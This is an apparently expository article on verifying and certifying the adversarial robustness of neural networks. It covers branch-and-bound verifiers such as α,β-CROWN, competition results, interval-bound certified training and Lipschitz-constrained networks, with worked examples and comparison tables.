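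Their verifier uses this regularity to save time. It fixes the signs of several ReLUs at once, in steps of increasing size, until the bound turns positive. Then it searches back for the shallowest point at which the proof works. On 500 problems with handwritten digits and small photographs, this reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

The main practical advantage of the approach is that it runs efficiently on graphics cards. Propagating linear bounds consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and a graphics card can process a large batch of subproblems together. A linear programming solver might find a tighter bound for each subproblem, but it takes far longer. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a solver of the kind Tjeng and colleagues used, to which it supplies its own tight bounds on the pre-activations.

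### Reusing what the search has already found

α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every remaining counterexample would have to satisfy. Suppose the search has proved the branch in which ReLUs 7 and 12 are on and ReLU 30 is off. Write s = 1 for a ReLU that is on and s = 0 for one that is off. Any counterexample must then satisfy

s7 + s12 − s30 ≤ 1,

because the only pattern that breaks this inequality is the one already ruled out. The program can add the inequality to other branches, again with a multiplier that is at least zero. A cut may remove some perfectly valid inputs from consideration, but never a counterexample.

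Clip-and-Verify, which the team added in 2025, applies similar reasoning to the input region. In the small example, the linear bound was m ≥ 0.5 − x1. This is already positive wherever x1 is below 0.5, so a counterexample could only lie in the strip from x1 = 0.5 to x1 = 1. In that strip, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line changes to 0.8z + 0.4. The new bound is

m ≥ 1.7 − 1.6x1 ≥ 0.1,

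which proves the property without a single split. Kaulen and colleagues give an example from the stability of learned controllers, where clipping reduced both the size of the problem and the total running time by more than half.

### The limit of bounding each neuron separately

Without clipping or splitting, −0.5 is the best bound on m that we can get by relaxing each ReLU separately. At the input (1, 0), both pre-activations are 1 and both ReLUs output 1. But the upper line allows any output up to 1.5, so the relaxation contains a point with h1 = h2 = 1.5 and m = −0.5. No cleverer line would exclude it. The upper line, together with the conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, encloses a triangle, and this triangle is already the smallest convex set that contains the graph of a single ReLU on that interval. (A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points.)

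Salman and colleagues called this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Methods that replace each ReLU by its own convex set differ in speed and in how close they come to the best bound of this type, but none can beat it, however long they run. Splitting and clipping get past the barrier by shrinking the intervals, which makes the triangles smaller. The alternative is to constrain several ReLUs together.

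In the example, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2 on the square. Adding this inequality gives m ≥ 0.5. With only two ReLUs, though, finding the inequality amounts to solving the original problem. In a larger network, verifiers look for joint inequalities on small groups of ReLUs, but doing so for every group takes a lot of computation.

Shmuel and Katz therefore generate them only for a few ReLUs, chosen by the same rules that normally decide where to split. This makes sense because those rules are meant to find ReLUs whose separate bounds are too loose. They added this to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, and tested it on fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. The new version solved 49% more problems than basic Marabou and took 17% less time. They compared it only with other methods inside Marabou, so we don't know whether α,β-CROWN would benefit as much.

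Semidefinite relaxations connect the neurons through products. A ReLU's output satisfies h² = hz, because either h = 0 or h = z. If we write this equation for both ReLUs in the example, add the two and rearrange, we get

(h1 + h2 − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2².

The right-hand side is at most 2, so h1 + h2 − x1 is at most √2. So h1 + h2 ≤ 1 + √2, and m is at least about 0.086. This bound is well below the true minimum of 0.5, but it is positive, so the proof succeeds without a split.

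A semidefinite program finds arguments of this kind automatically. It treats the product of any two variables as a new variable and requires the square of every linear combination of the variables to be at least zero. The best bound the standard program can give for the example is 0.086. But the program can become large, because a thousand variables have about half a million products.

A tighter version, the doubly non-negative relaxation, also requires the product of two non-negative quantities to be non-negative. The ordinary semidefinite program doesn't enforce this. In the example, h1 − (x1 + x2) and h2 − (x1 − x2) are never negative, yet in the ordinary program's best solution the variable for their product is about −0.21.

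Rosen (2026) explains in *(DNN)^2* that a still tighter formulation, the completely positive program, has no gap but is NP-hard to solve. The doubly non-negative version is tractable in principle, but at practical sizes it is too large for standard solvers. Rosen uses a factorisation to shrink the problem, but a solver for the factorised problem can stop before it reaches the global minimum. The value it returns is then above the minimum of the relaxation and may also be above the true minimum of the margin, in which case it is not a valid lower bound. With α and β, by contrast, stopping early is always safe.

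Rosen therefore adds a procedure that tries to prove that the solution is the global minimum. In the experiments, the bounds were consistently tighter than those of the standard semidefinite method and often matched the exact answer. Making such relaxations fast enough for large image classifiers is still an open problem. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues note that the best competitors all combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics cards.

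### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its regular track, each a set of related questions. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,575 correct answers (1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples). NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 2,437.

By the July 2026 competition in Lisbon, the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks and 3,373 questions. α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of them correctly, or 94%, and got one wrong. Vibecheck, a newcomer, answered 3,108 correctly and got none wrong in this track. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It uses much the same methods as α,β-CROWN, namely linear bounds with optimised slopes, and branch and bound on a graphics card.

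A useful comparison is SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered as a deliberately basic baseline. It runs an attack, then tries linear bounds, then linear bounds with optimised slopes, and gives up if these fail. It never splits. The table compares its results in 2026 with those of α,β-CROWN:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Questions | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 violated | 54 proved, 38 violated |
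| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 150 | 121 proved, 29 violated | 120 proved, 29 violated |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 proved, 33 violated | 0 proved, 33 violated |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 proved, 38 violated | 0 proved, 35 violated |
| All 24 benchmarks | – | 3,373 | 1,982 proved, 1,182 violated | 544 proved, 1,007 violated |

CIFAR-100 consists of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and TinyImageNet of somewhat larger ones in 200 classes. The networks for both are residual, meaning they have shortcuts that carry values past some layers. They have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost a standard ResNet-18, a popular design for image recognition. The time limit was 100 seconds per question.

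SuperSimple found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only about a quarter as many proofs. So attacks detect most of the violated properties, and α,β-CROWN's additional techniques are needed mainly for proofs. On the malware networks, though, those techniques made almost no difference.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image classifier VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in its benchmark. Some of these properties allow changes to just one pixel, and a small enough change leaves most ReLUs stable. But no verifier proved any of the 45 properties of three traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million parameters each. Those networks round many of their internal values to −1 or 1, which makes them hard to bound. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and the other nine remain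 open.

Rewriting a network can make the same property harder to prove, even when the network still computes exactly the same function. One benchmark does this by replacing stable ReLUs in existing networks with unstable ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 of its problems.

### How the choice of questions shapes the scores

None of these percentages is a certified accuracy. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark organisers picked test images at random but removed every image that plain linear bounds could already prove robust. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that wrongly report a proof. The filter explains much of SuperSimple's zero in the table. It also means that α,β-CROWN's 80% was measured on harder images, and the share of settled questions would be higher on the full test set.

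The competitors also help select the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 in 2026, including CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Teams can tune their programs to each benchmark, although in 2025 they had to finalize their settings before the final questions became public. Because the benchmarks change, the rise from 2,575 to 3,164 correct answers is a poor measure of a single year's progress.

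A benchmark that Kaulen built from six image classifiers, all trained to be easy to verify, shows most clearly how much the selection of questions can matter. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It failed to finish on 5% of the 60,000 questions, and on 14% for the worst network. For the competition, Kaulen picked ten questions per network and deliberately favoured slow ones. Three of each ten had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and another three had not finished. The verifier had less time for each of these 60 questions and left 37% of them unanswered.

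## Training a network so that its robustness can be proved

The six classifiers in Kaulen's benchmark came from certified training, which includes a bound on the network's worst-case behaviour in training to make the network easier to verify afterwards. Most research on certified training uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs. The perturbation balls are usually ℓ∞ balls with ε = 2/255 or 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so these balls allow every value to change by up to 2 or 8 levels.

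### Why proofs fail on ordinary networks

An ordinarily trained classifier usually isn't robust, so there is little robustness to prove. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) reports one that misclassified 16.66% of the CIFAR-10 test images without an attack and 87.24% under attack at 2/255.

Adversarial training can make a network more robust to attacks, but that robustness can still be hard to prove. The method runs an attack such as PGD on every training image and trains the network on the altered images. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, Alessandro De Palma trained a network this way that classified 88.23% of the test images correctly, and 73.26% under a strong set of attacks called AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 2/255. But a branch-and-bound verifier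 with ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, a network of the same design classified 41.62% correctly under attack, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any image.

Many of these images are probably robust, but the bounds are too loose to prove it. If every input to a layer can vary by up to r, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and weights that average 0.03 in size can vary by up to 30r. Interval bounds therefore grow with every layer, and even the tighter linear bounds leave more unstable ReLUs than branch and bound can handle. Adversarial training does nothing to prevent this because its loss depends only on the outputs for individual images.

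### Putting the bound into the loss

Gowal and colleagues trained networks with interval bound propagation (IBP). Training means adjusting the weights to lower a number called the loss, and in IBP the loss comes from the interval bounds. For one training image, the procedure is:

1. Start with a box whose centre c is the image and whose radius r is ε for every input.
2. At a linear layer with weights W and biases b, the new centre is Wc + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
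3. At a ReLU, the box runs from ReLU(c − r) to ReLU(c + r). Its midpoint is the new centre and half its width is the new radius.
4. At the end, compute a centre and a radius for the margin over each of the nine wrong classes. The centre minus the radius is the worst-case margin mj.
5. Compute the loss log(1 + e^(−m1) + … + e^(−m9)) and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

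The formula in step 5 is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, except that it uses worst-case margins. No image in the ball has a margin below mj, so the result is an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. Computing it takes about as long as running the network twice.

The pencil-and-paper network shows what such training does to the weights. Give x2 an adjustable weight w:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2), m = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

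With w = 1 this is the original network. Both pre-activations have centre 0 and radius 1 + w, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1 + w, and the interval bound on the margin is 2.5 − 2(1 + w) = 0.5 − 2w. At w = 1 the bound is −1.5, as before. Training lowers w, and once w is below 0.25 the interval bound proves the property. But the true minimum of the margin is 0.5 for every w from 0 to 1, so training has made the property easier to prove without making the network any more robust. The network also makes less use of x2, which would have reduced its accuracy if x2 carried useful information.

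Starting with the full ε makes training unstable because the first bounds are very wide. Researchers therefore train briefly with the ordinary loss and then raise ε gradually from 0. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the commonly used schedule, which raises ε exponentially for the first quarter of this phase and linearly after that. The original method needed hundreds of passes through the training images to raise ε. Shi and colleagues shortened this phase in 2021, partly by starting from smaller weights that keep the first intervals narrow. De Palma's training at 2/255 takes 160 passes, and ε rises during 80 of them. Training with a somewhat larger ε than the one to be certified can also help.

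### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

The interval loss is too pessimistic, and the loss on an adversarial example is too optimistic because the attack may have missed a worse one. The true worst-case loss lies between the two. Since about 2020, the most successful methods have combined them:

- SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) first runs an attack, then computes interval bounds on a small box near the adversarial example, inside the full ball.
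- MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) uses α times the interval loss plus 1 − α times the attack loss.
- CC-IBP, from the same 2024 work, averages the margins in this way before it computes the loss.

The best weights for the interval loss differ a lot between the two radii. For MTL-IBP, De Palma uses α = 0.004 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255, so a very small weight is enough at the smaller radius.

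These mixed losses are no longer guaranteed to be upper bounds. That doesn't affect the soundness of the final certificates, because a verifier produces them after training and its proofs don't depend on how the weights were found. But verifying these networks takes more work. For the 2024 MTL-IBP network at 2/255, methods without branch and bound proved 51.35% of the test images robust, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%.

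De Palma's newest method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher to CC-IBP. The teacher is an adversarially trained network like the one above, and the new network pays a penalty when the values in its last hidden layer differ from the teacher's. Although verifiers can prove almost nothing about the teacher, it helps. At 2/255, the average standard accuracy over six runs rose from 79.83% to 81.59%, and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. (Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.)

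### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2026

The table gives standard accuracy and then certified accuracy, in percent. "Retuned" refers to networks that Kaulen and colleagues trained in 2026 after an automated search through 300 settings for each method and radius. The 2018 result at 8/255 is the figure quoted in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019).

| Method | 2/255, published | 2/255, retuned | 8/255, published | 8/255, retuned |
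|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2018 | 70.2 / 50.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 49.5 / 32.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| SABR, 2023 | 79.2 / 62.8 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | 80.1 / 63.2 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| CC-Dist, 2026 | 81.6 / 64.4 | – | 55.2 / 35.1 | – |

Certified accuracy has risen by more than 14 percentage points in eight years at radius 2/255, but by about three at 8/255, where the retuned 2018 method does as well as any newer method in the table. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

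Some of the progress at 2/255 came from better settings rather than better methods. In the published figures, SABR is about 9 points ahead of CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy, but after retuning the lead is 3.5 points. Not all of this narrowing is due to tuning, because the retuned networks also benefit from a newer architecture and a stronger verifier. SABR and MTL-IBP are now so close that the choice between them depends on whether standard accuracy, where SABR tends to be better, or certified accuracy matters more.

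All the 2026 figures are also somewhat too high, because both De Palma and Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the test images. This is common in the field, and they did it to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on a separate fifth of the training images instead, every method did worse on the test images at 2/255. They also found that results can vary by about half a point between training runs with the same settings, so the difference between 64.4% and 64.5% is too small to be meaningful.

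The adversarially trained networks above have the same seven-layer architecture as De Palma's certified ones. They reach 73.26% accuracy under attack at 2/255 and 41.62% at 8/255. Their standard accuracy at 8/255 is also much higher, 78.16% against about 55% for the certified networks. With larger networks and more training data, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in 2024, roughly twice the best certified figure in the table. The true robustness of these networks is unlikely to be as low as half these empirical figures.

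A better verifier would do little to close the gap at 8/255. The CC-Dist networks classify 36.40% of the test images correctly under attack, and 35.05% are already certified, so a perfect verifier could add at most 1.35 points. At 2/255 it could add about 6. The main problem at 8/255 is that the trained networks aren't very accurate. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations there, since the best certified accuracy in his comparison, 40.39%, belongs to SortNet, a network designed so that its output can't change quickly as its input changes.

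### Why looser bounds often train better

Interval bounds are the loosest of the common relaxations, but training with tighter ones usually doesn't give better networks. CROWN-IBP, for example, computes the final margins with backward linear bounds and only the earlier layers with intervals, and its inventors found it best to shift towards pure intervals as ε rises. Kaulen and colleagues found that keeping some weight on the linear bounds until the end of training helps at ε = 2/255, but that this weight has to fall almost to zero at 8/255.

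The usual explanation is that tight bounds make the loss hard to minimise. Gradient descent works well only if a small change in the weights causes a small change in the loss. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, backward linear bounds use a lower line αz. A popular rule sets the slope α to 1 if u is greater than −l, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose l = −2. If u = 1.99, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If u = 2.01, the slope is 1 and the lower bound is −2. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the bound by 2. The interval bound is 0 in both cases, and in general the ends of an interval move continuously with the weights. De Palma likewise attributes the success of loose relaxations to their relative smoothness and continuity.

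If this is right, tight bounds should work once the loss is smooth. Balauca and colleagues tested this in 2025 by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smoothed it and made training with tight relaxations possible. The looseness of interval bounds therefore seems to be a side effect of the smoothness that makes them useful, rather than an advantage in itself.

Interval bounds are very loose on ordinary networks, but this matters less than it seems because training adapts the weights to the bounds, as it did with w in the example. That adaptation still has a drawback, and theorists have tried to find out whether it is unavoidable.

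### What interval bounds can prove in principle

The classical universal approximation theorem goes back to work in 1989 by Cybenko and by Hornik and colleagues. It shows that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error δ > 0, there is a network with a single hidden layer whose output is within δ of f everywhere on the set. The layer must be allowed to be as wide as necessary, and the activation function must be suitable, as ReLU is. The theorem doesn't give a practical limit on the width or guarantee that training will find the network. It also doesn't establish whether properties of the network could be proved with little computation.

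Baader and colleagues showed that interval bounds can be enough. They proved that, for the same f and δ, there is a single ReLU network for which interval propagation over any box inside the input set gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on that box. When the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical statement.

The proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, like a contour map, and builds a small network for each slice. Each network's output stays between 0 and 1, even under interval propagation. The network consists of "bumps" that equal 1 on a rectangle of a fine grid and drop to 0 before the next grid point. The interval bounds are exact for any slice that lies clearly above or below the values of f on a given box. At most four slices can cause an error, two at the lower bound and two at the upper, and each contributes at most δ/2.

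So if an accurate and robust CIFAR-10 classifier exists, there is also one that interval bounds can prove robust, though with a slightly smaller margin. But the construction is impractical, because even with only two grid points per input, a grid for 3,072 inputs has more than 10⁹⁰⁰ points. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2020) extends the theorem to many other activation functions and shows that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient general construction exists. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a similar result for networks that compute with rounded numbers.

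In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) then proved a seemingly opposite result. Their example has three points on a line: −2 and 2 should get a negative output, and 0 a positive one. The balls around these points don't overlap when ε is below 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that no ReLU network, of any size or shape, allows interval bounds to prove robustness at all three points for every ε below 1.

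Suppose there were such a network. Its output would be negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. The main step of the proof shows that if a ReLU network has the same output at both ends of an interval, then there is a strictly smaller interval inside it on which the interval bounds include that output. So for some ε below 1, the bounds for the middle point include 0, and they cannot prove that the network is robust there.

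The two theorems are compatible because they choose things in a different order. Consider

1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which equals 1 − |x| and classifies all three points correctly. It is robust at 0 for every ε below 1. But on the interval from −ε to ε each ReLU can reach ε, so the interval bound is 1 − 2ε, and the proof works only for ε below 0.5. Now apply the theorem of Baader and colleagues to the function 1 − |x| with δ = 0.01. It provides another network whose interval bound is at least 1 − ε − 0.01, which is positive for every ε below 0.99. With a smaller δ one gets to 0.999, and so on. If we fix ε first, a suitable network exists. Mirman and colleagues fix the network first and then ask for every ε up to the point where the balls touch.

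They suggest that their theorem explains why certified accuracy is so much lower than standard accuracy. This is doubtful for CIFAR-10, because the balls around images of different classes don't come close to touching. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that such images are more than 0.2 apart in ℓ∞ distance, while two balls of radius 8/255 touch when their centers are about 0.06 apart.

With one hidden layer, the limits are stricter and don't depend on balls that nearly touch. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and require outputs that alternate between −1 and 1. For a radius α of at most 1, interval bounds can't prove the robustness of any one-hidden-layer ReLU network on 2/α + 5 or more of these points, with 2/α rounded up. For α = 0.5, nine points are too many. Although one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function, it isn't enough to make the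 approximation provable with intervals. This doesn't contradict Baader and colleagues' result either, because their networks have more layers.

### Do ambiguous images set a ceiling?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, look instead for a limit on certified robust accuracy that comes from the data. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when some inputs could belong to more than one class. Their example is a photograph that looks like a cat but could also be the back of a dog.

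They argue that robustness makes this worse because a robust classifier has to assign each image's label to the whole ball around that image. They model this by spreading each label evenly over its ball, which blurs the distribution of each class, and they prove that this blurring cannot lower the Bayes error. They then count every input too close to a boundary between the blurred classes as an error, and add the error from the remaining ambiguity elsewhere. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this limits certified accuracy to 67.49% for any network and training method. The best 2026 results are three points below that limit. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) derives a similar limit for a weaker requirement, which allows a network to fail on a small part of the ball. That limit corresponds to full robustness in a much smaller ball.

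Calculating the ceiling requires knowing the distribution of all possible images. Zhang and Sun estimate it from the available photographs with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hump on each one and adds the humps up. The estimate is very rough because the images have 3,072 dimensions and there are only tens of thousands of them, and the humps themselves can create overlap between classes.

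One objection is that the classes in real image collections are well separated, as the measurements by Yang and colleagues indicate. Zhang and Sun reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This shows that some labels are uncertain, but Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error without any robustness requirement is only about 5%, so most of the 32.5% they count as lost comes from the blurring.

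The blurring step can also exaggerate the loss. If all cats are at 0 on a line, all dogs are at 2.5, and ε is 1, the balls run from −1 to 1 and from 1.5 to 3.5. A classifier that switches from cat to dog at 1.25 is then correct and robust on every example, but Zhang and Sun's formula gives a ceiling of 75%. This is because the formula measures robustness at points drawn from the blurred distribution, some of which lie closer to the boundary than any real example.

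Attack results also suggest that the 67.49% ceiling is too low. De Palma's adversarially trained network keeps 73.26% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues keeps about 74% at 8/255, and any image that is robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. The ceiling could hold only if AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for about 6% of test images on both networks.

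## Networks built so that their output cannot change quickly

SortNet, which has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in De Palma's comparison, comes from a different line of research than interval bounds and branch and bound. Those methods examine one perturbation ball at a time, while SortNet and related networks are built to limit how fast their output can change anywhere. Once we know that limit, we can prove robustness at an input by running the network on it once.

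### The certificate and its proof

A Lipschitz constant of the margin m is a number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The network is robust at x for distance ε if every margin there exceeds L times ε. The proof takes one line: if x′ is within ε of x, then m(x′) ≥ m(x) − Lε > 0. Equivalently, the margin divided by L is a radius within which the competing class can't win.

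Some researchers bound how fast the whole list of scores can change, instead of bounding each margin separately. The difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the list, so Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, divide the margin by √2·L. The argument also works for distances other than ℓ2, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the general theorem. Most of this research uses ℓ2, where good values of L are easier to find.

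When two inputs x and x′ pass through a linear layer Wx + b, the bias cancels, and the difference between the outputs is W(x − x′). The spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid L.

The first layer of the pencil-and-paper network turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2). The squared length of the result is 2(x1² + x2²), so this layer stretches every vector by a factor of √2. The last layer computes 2.5 − h1 − h2. Its weights form the single row (−1, −1), whose spectral norm is its length, √2. Therefore L = √2 × √2 = 2. At the origin m = 2.5, which gives a proved radius of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25.

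This radius is exact, because m is 0 at (1.25, 0). But it doesn't prove the original property, since the corners of the square are about 1.41 from the origin. No ℓ2 ball around the origin can prove it, because any ball that reaches the corners also contains (1.3, 0), where m = −0.1. One could instead cover the square with smaller balls. The margin is at least 0.5 everywhere on the square, so every point has a proved radius of at least 0.25. With 3,072 inputs, though, this would take far too many balls to be practical.

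### Why the bound is usually loose

The product of the norms is often much larger than the best possible L. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both of its layers have norm √2, so the product is 2, but the best possible L is 1. The product is too large because the norms don't reflect that the two ReLUs are never on at the same time. If we apply the network ten times, the result is still |x|, but the bound is 1,024.

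*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the product bound holds for every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, so it can't use properties specific to ReLU. The product bound also doesn't account for the fact that a layer may shrink the directions the previous layer stretched most. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) obtains tighter bounds by multiplying matrices before taking the norm, which lets such effects cancel. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the smallest valid L is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer.

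In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) obtained a product above 10 million for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. With that bound, the radius that can be proved for a margin of 10 is less than a millionth. The steepest slopes they found by searching close to the test images averaged only 96.

A better bound alone would not be enough to prove many ordinary networks robust, because their output really does change quickly. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary network around one CIFAR-10 photograph. The margin falls from 10.2 at the photograph to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a limited Lipschitz constant has a proved radius of 0.24 at the same photograph.

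### Training and building for a small constant

Leino and colleagues make the certificate part of the classifier by adding a class that means "not provably robust". Its score is the highest that any competing class could reach after a change of size ε, namely the competitor's present score plus Lε. This class therefore scores highest whenever the certificate fails. It is never the right answer for a training image, so ordinary training penalises every image that the network can't certify. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because L grows tenfold too, so training has to increase the margins relative to L.

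On CIFAR-10, this reduced the product of the norms to 15.8. The new networks reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with deterministic proofs. The steepest slope that Leino and colleagues could find was 11.0, so the true Lipschitz constant L lies between 11.0 and 15.8. Even with L = 11.0, certified accuracy would have risen only to about 64%.

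A single L for the entire input space may be larger than necessary near the images, since the steepest slope could be far from any of them, but Leino and colleagues proved that a suitable classifier can avoid this problem. Suppose a classifier is provably robust on some finite set of points when we use a separate, local L for each. Then points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so we can construct another classifier whose output grows steadily with the distance from the boundary between the classes, and a single L certifies all the same points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training finds this classifier, or that the product of the norms comes close to its true Lipschitz constant.

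Most later designs fix the constant at 1 by giving every layer a constant of 1. If each layer's largest singular value is 1 but the others are 0.1, most differences between inputs shrink tenfold at each layer, and the margins become tiny while the bound stays at 1. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The first layer of the small example becomes orthogonal if we divide it by √2.

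Brau and colleagues sort the ways of keeping a matrix orthogonal by where they act:

- A penalty in the loss pulls W towards orthogonality but doesn't get it there exactly, so the constant is only approximately 1.
- A formula can produce an orthogonal matrix from any square matrix θ, for example exp(θ − θᵀ). Training adjusts θ freely, but has to evaluate the formula at every step.
- The training algorithm can start from an orthogonal matrix and change it only by small rotations.

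The activation function also affects how steep the network can be. Wherever a ReLU is off, its output stops changing, and the network loses some of the steepness it is allowed. A popular replacement, MinMax, takes two numbers and outputs the larger one and then the smaller one. Because it only reorders them, it doesn't reduce the steepness. Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks built from such sorting functions can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 and a single output. Murari and colleagues showed in 2025 that ReLU networks can do this too if they have shortcuts past their layers.

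### Two billion parameters

For years these networks stayed small, mainly because orthogonal layers made training slow. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced the computation needed for the rotations that update these layers. Each training step in a large network is small, so they approximate the rotation by the first few terms of a series. Once per pass through the training images, they reset every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one, which stops the approximation errors from building up.

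LipNeXt also gave up convolutions. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves all lengths only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign, assuming that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

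The table gives Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in percent. The last two networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
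| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| BRO, artificial images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, artificial images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |

These radii are ℓ2 distances, unlike those used for interval training. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 levels, or all 3,072 to change by about 0.65 of a level each. The ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1.95/255, so the last network in the table is also certified for that ℓ∞ ball on at least 55.8% of the test images. Networks trained specifically for ℓ∞ reach about 64% at 2/255, without artificial images.

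The largest LipNeXt has two billion parameters and classifies ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At ε = 36/255, its standard accuracy is 57.0% and its certified accuracy is 41.2%. That certified accuracy is only half a point higher than that of BRONet, which has 86 million parameters but was trained with artificial images. The gain is larger at ε = 1, where a separately trained LipNeXt of the same size reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network with 51 million parameters. A LipNeXt with half as many parameters reaches 21.1%.

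Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to build this way. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other, so the slope of their output grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Cost per input

Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds on a graphics card, or 0.04 milliseconds per image. Branch and bound can take many minutes on a single image. A Lipschitz certificate also gives a radius, so one run of the network is enough for every ε, whereas a verifier has to be run again for each one.

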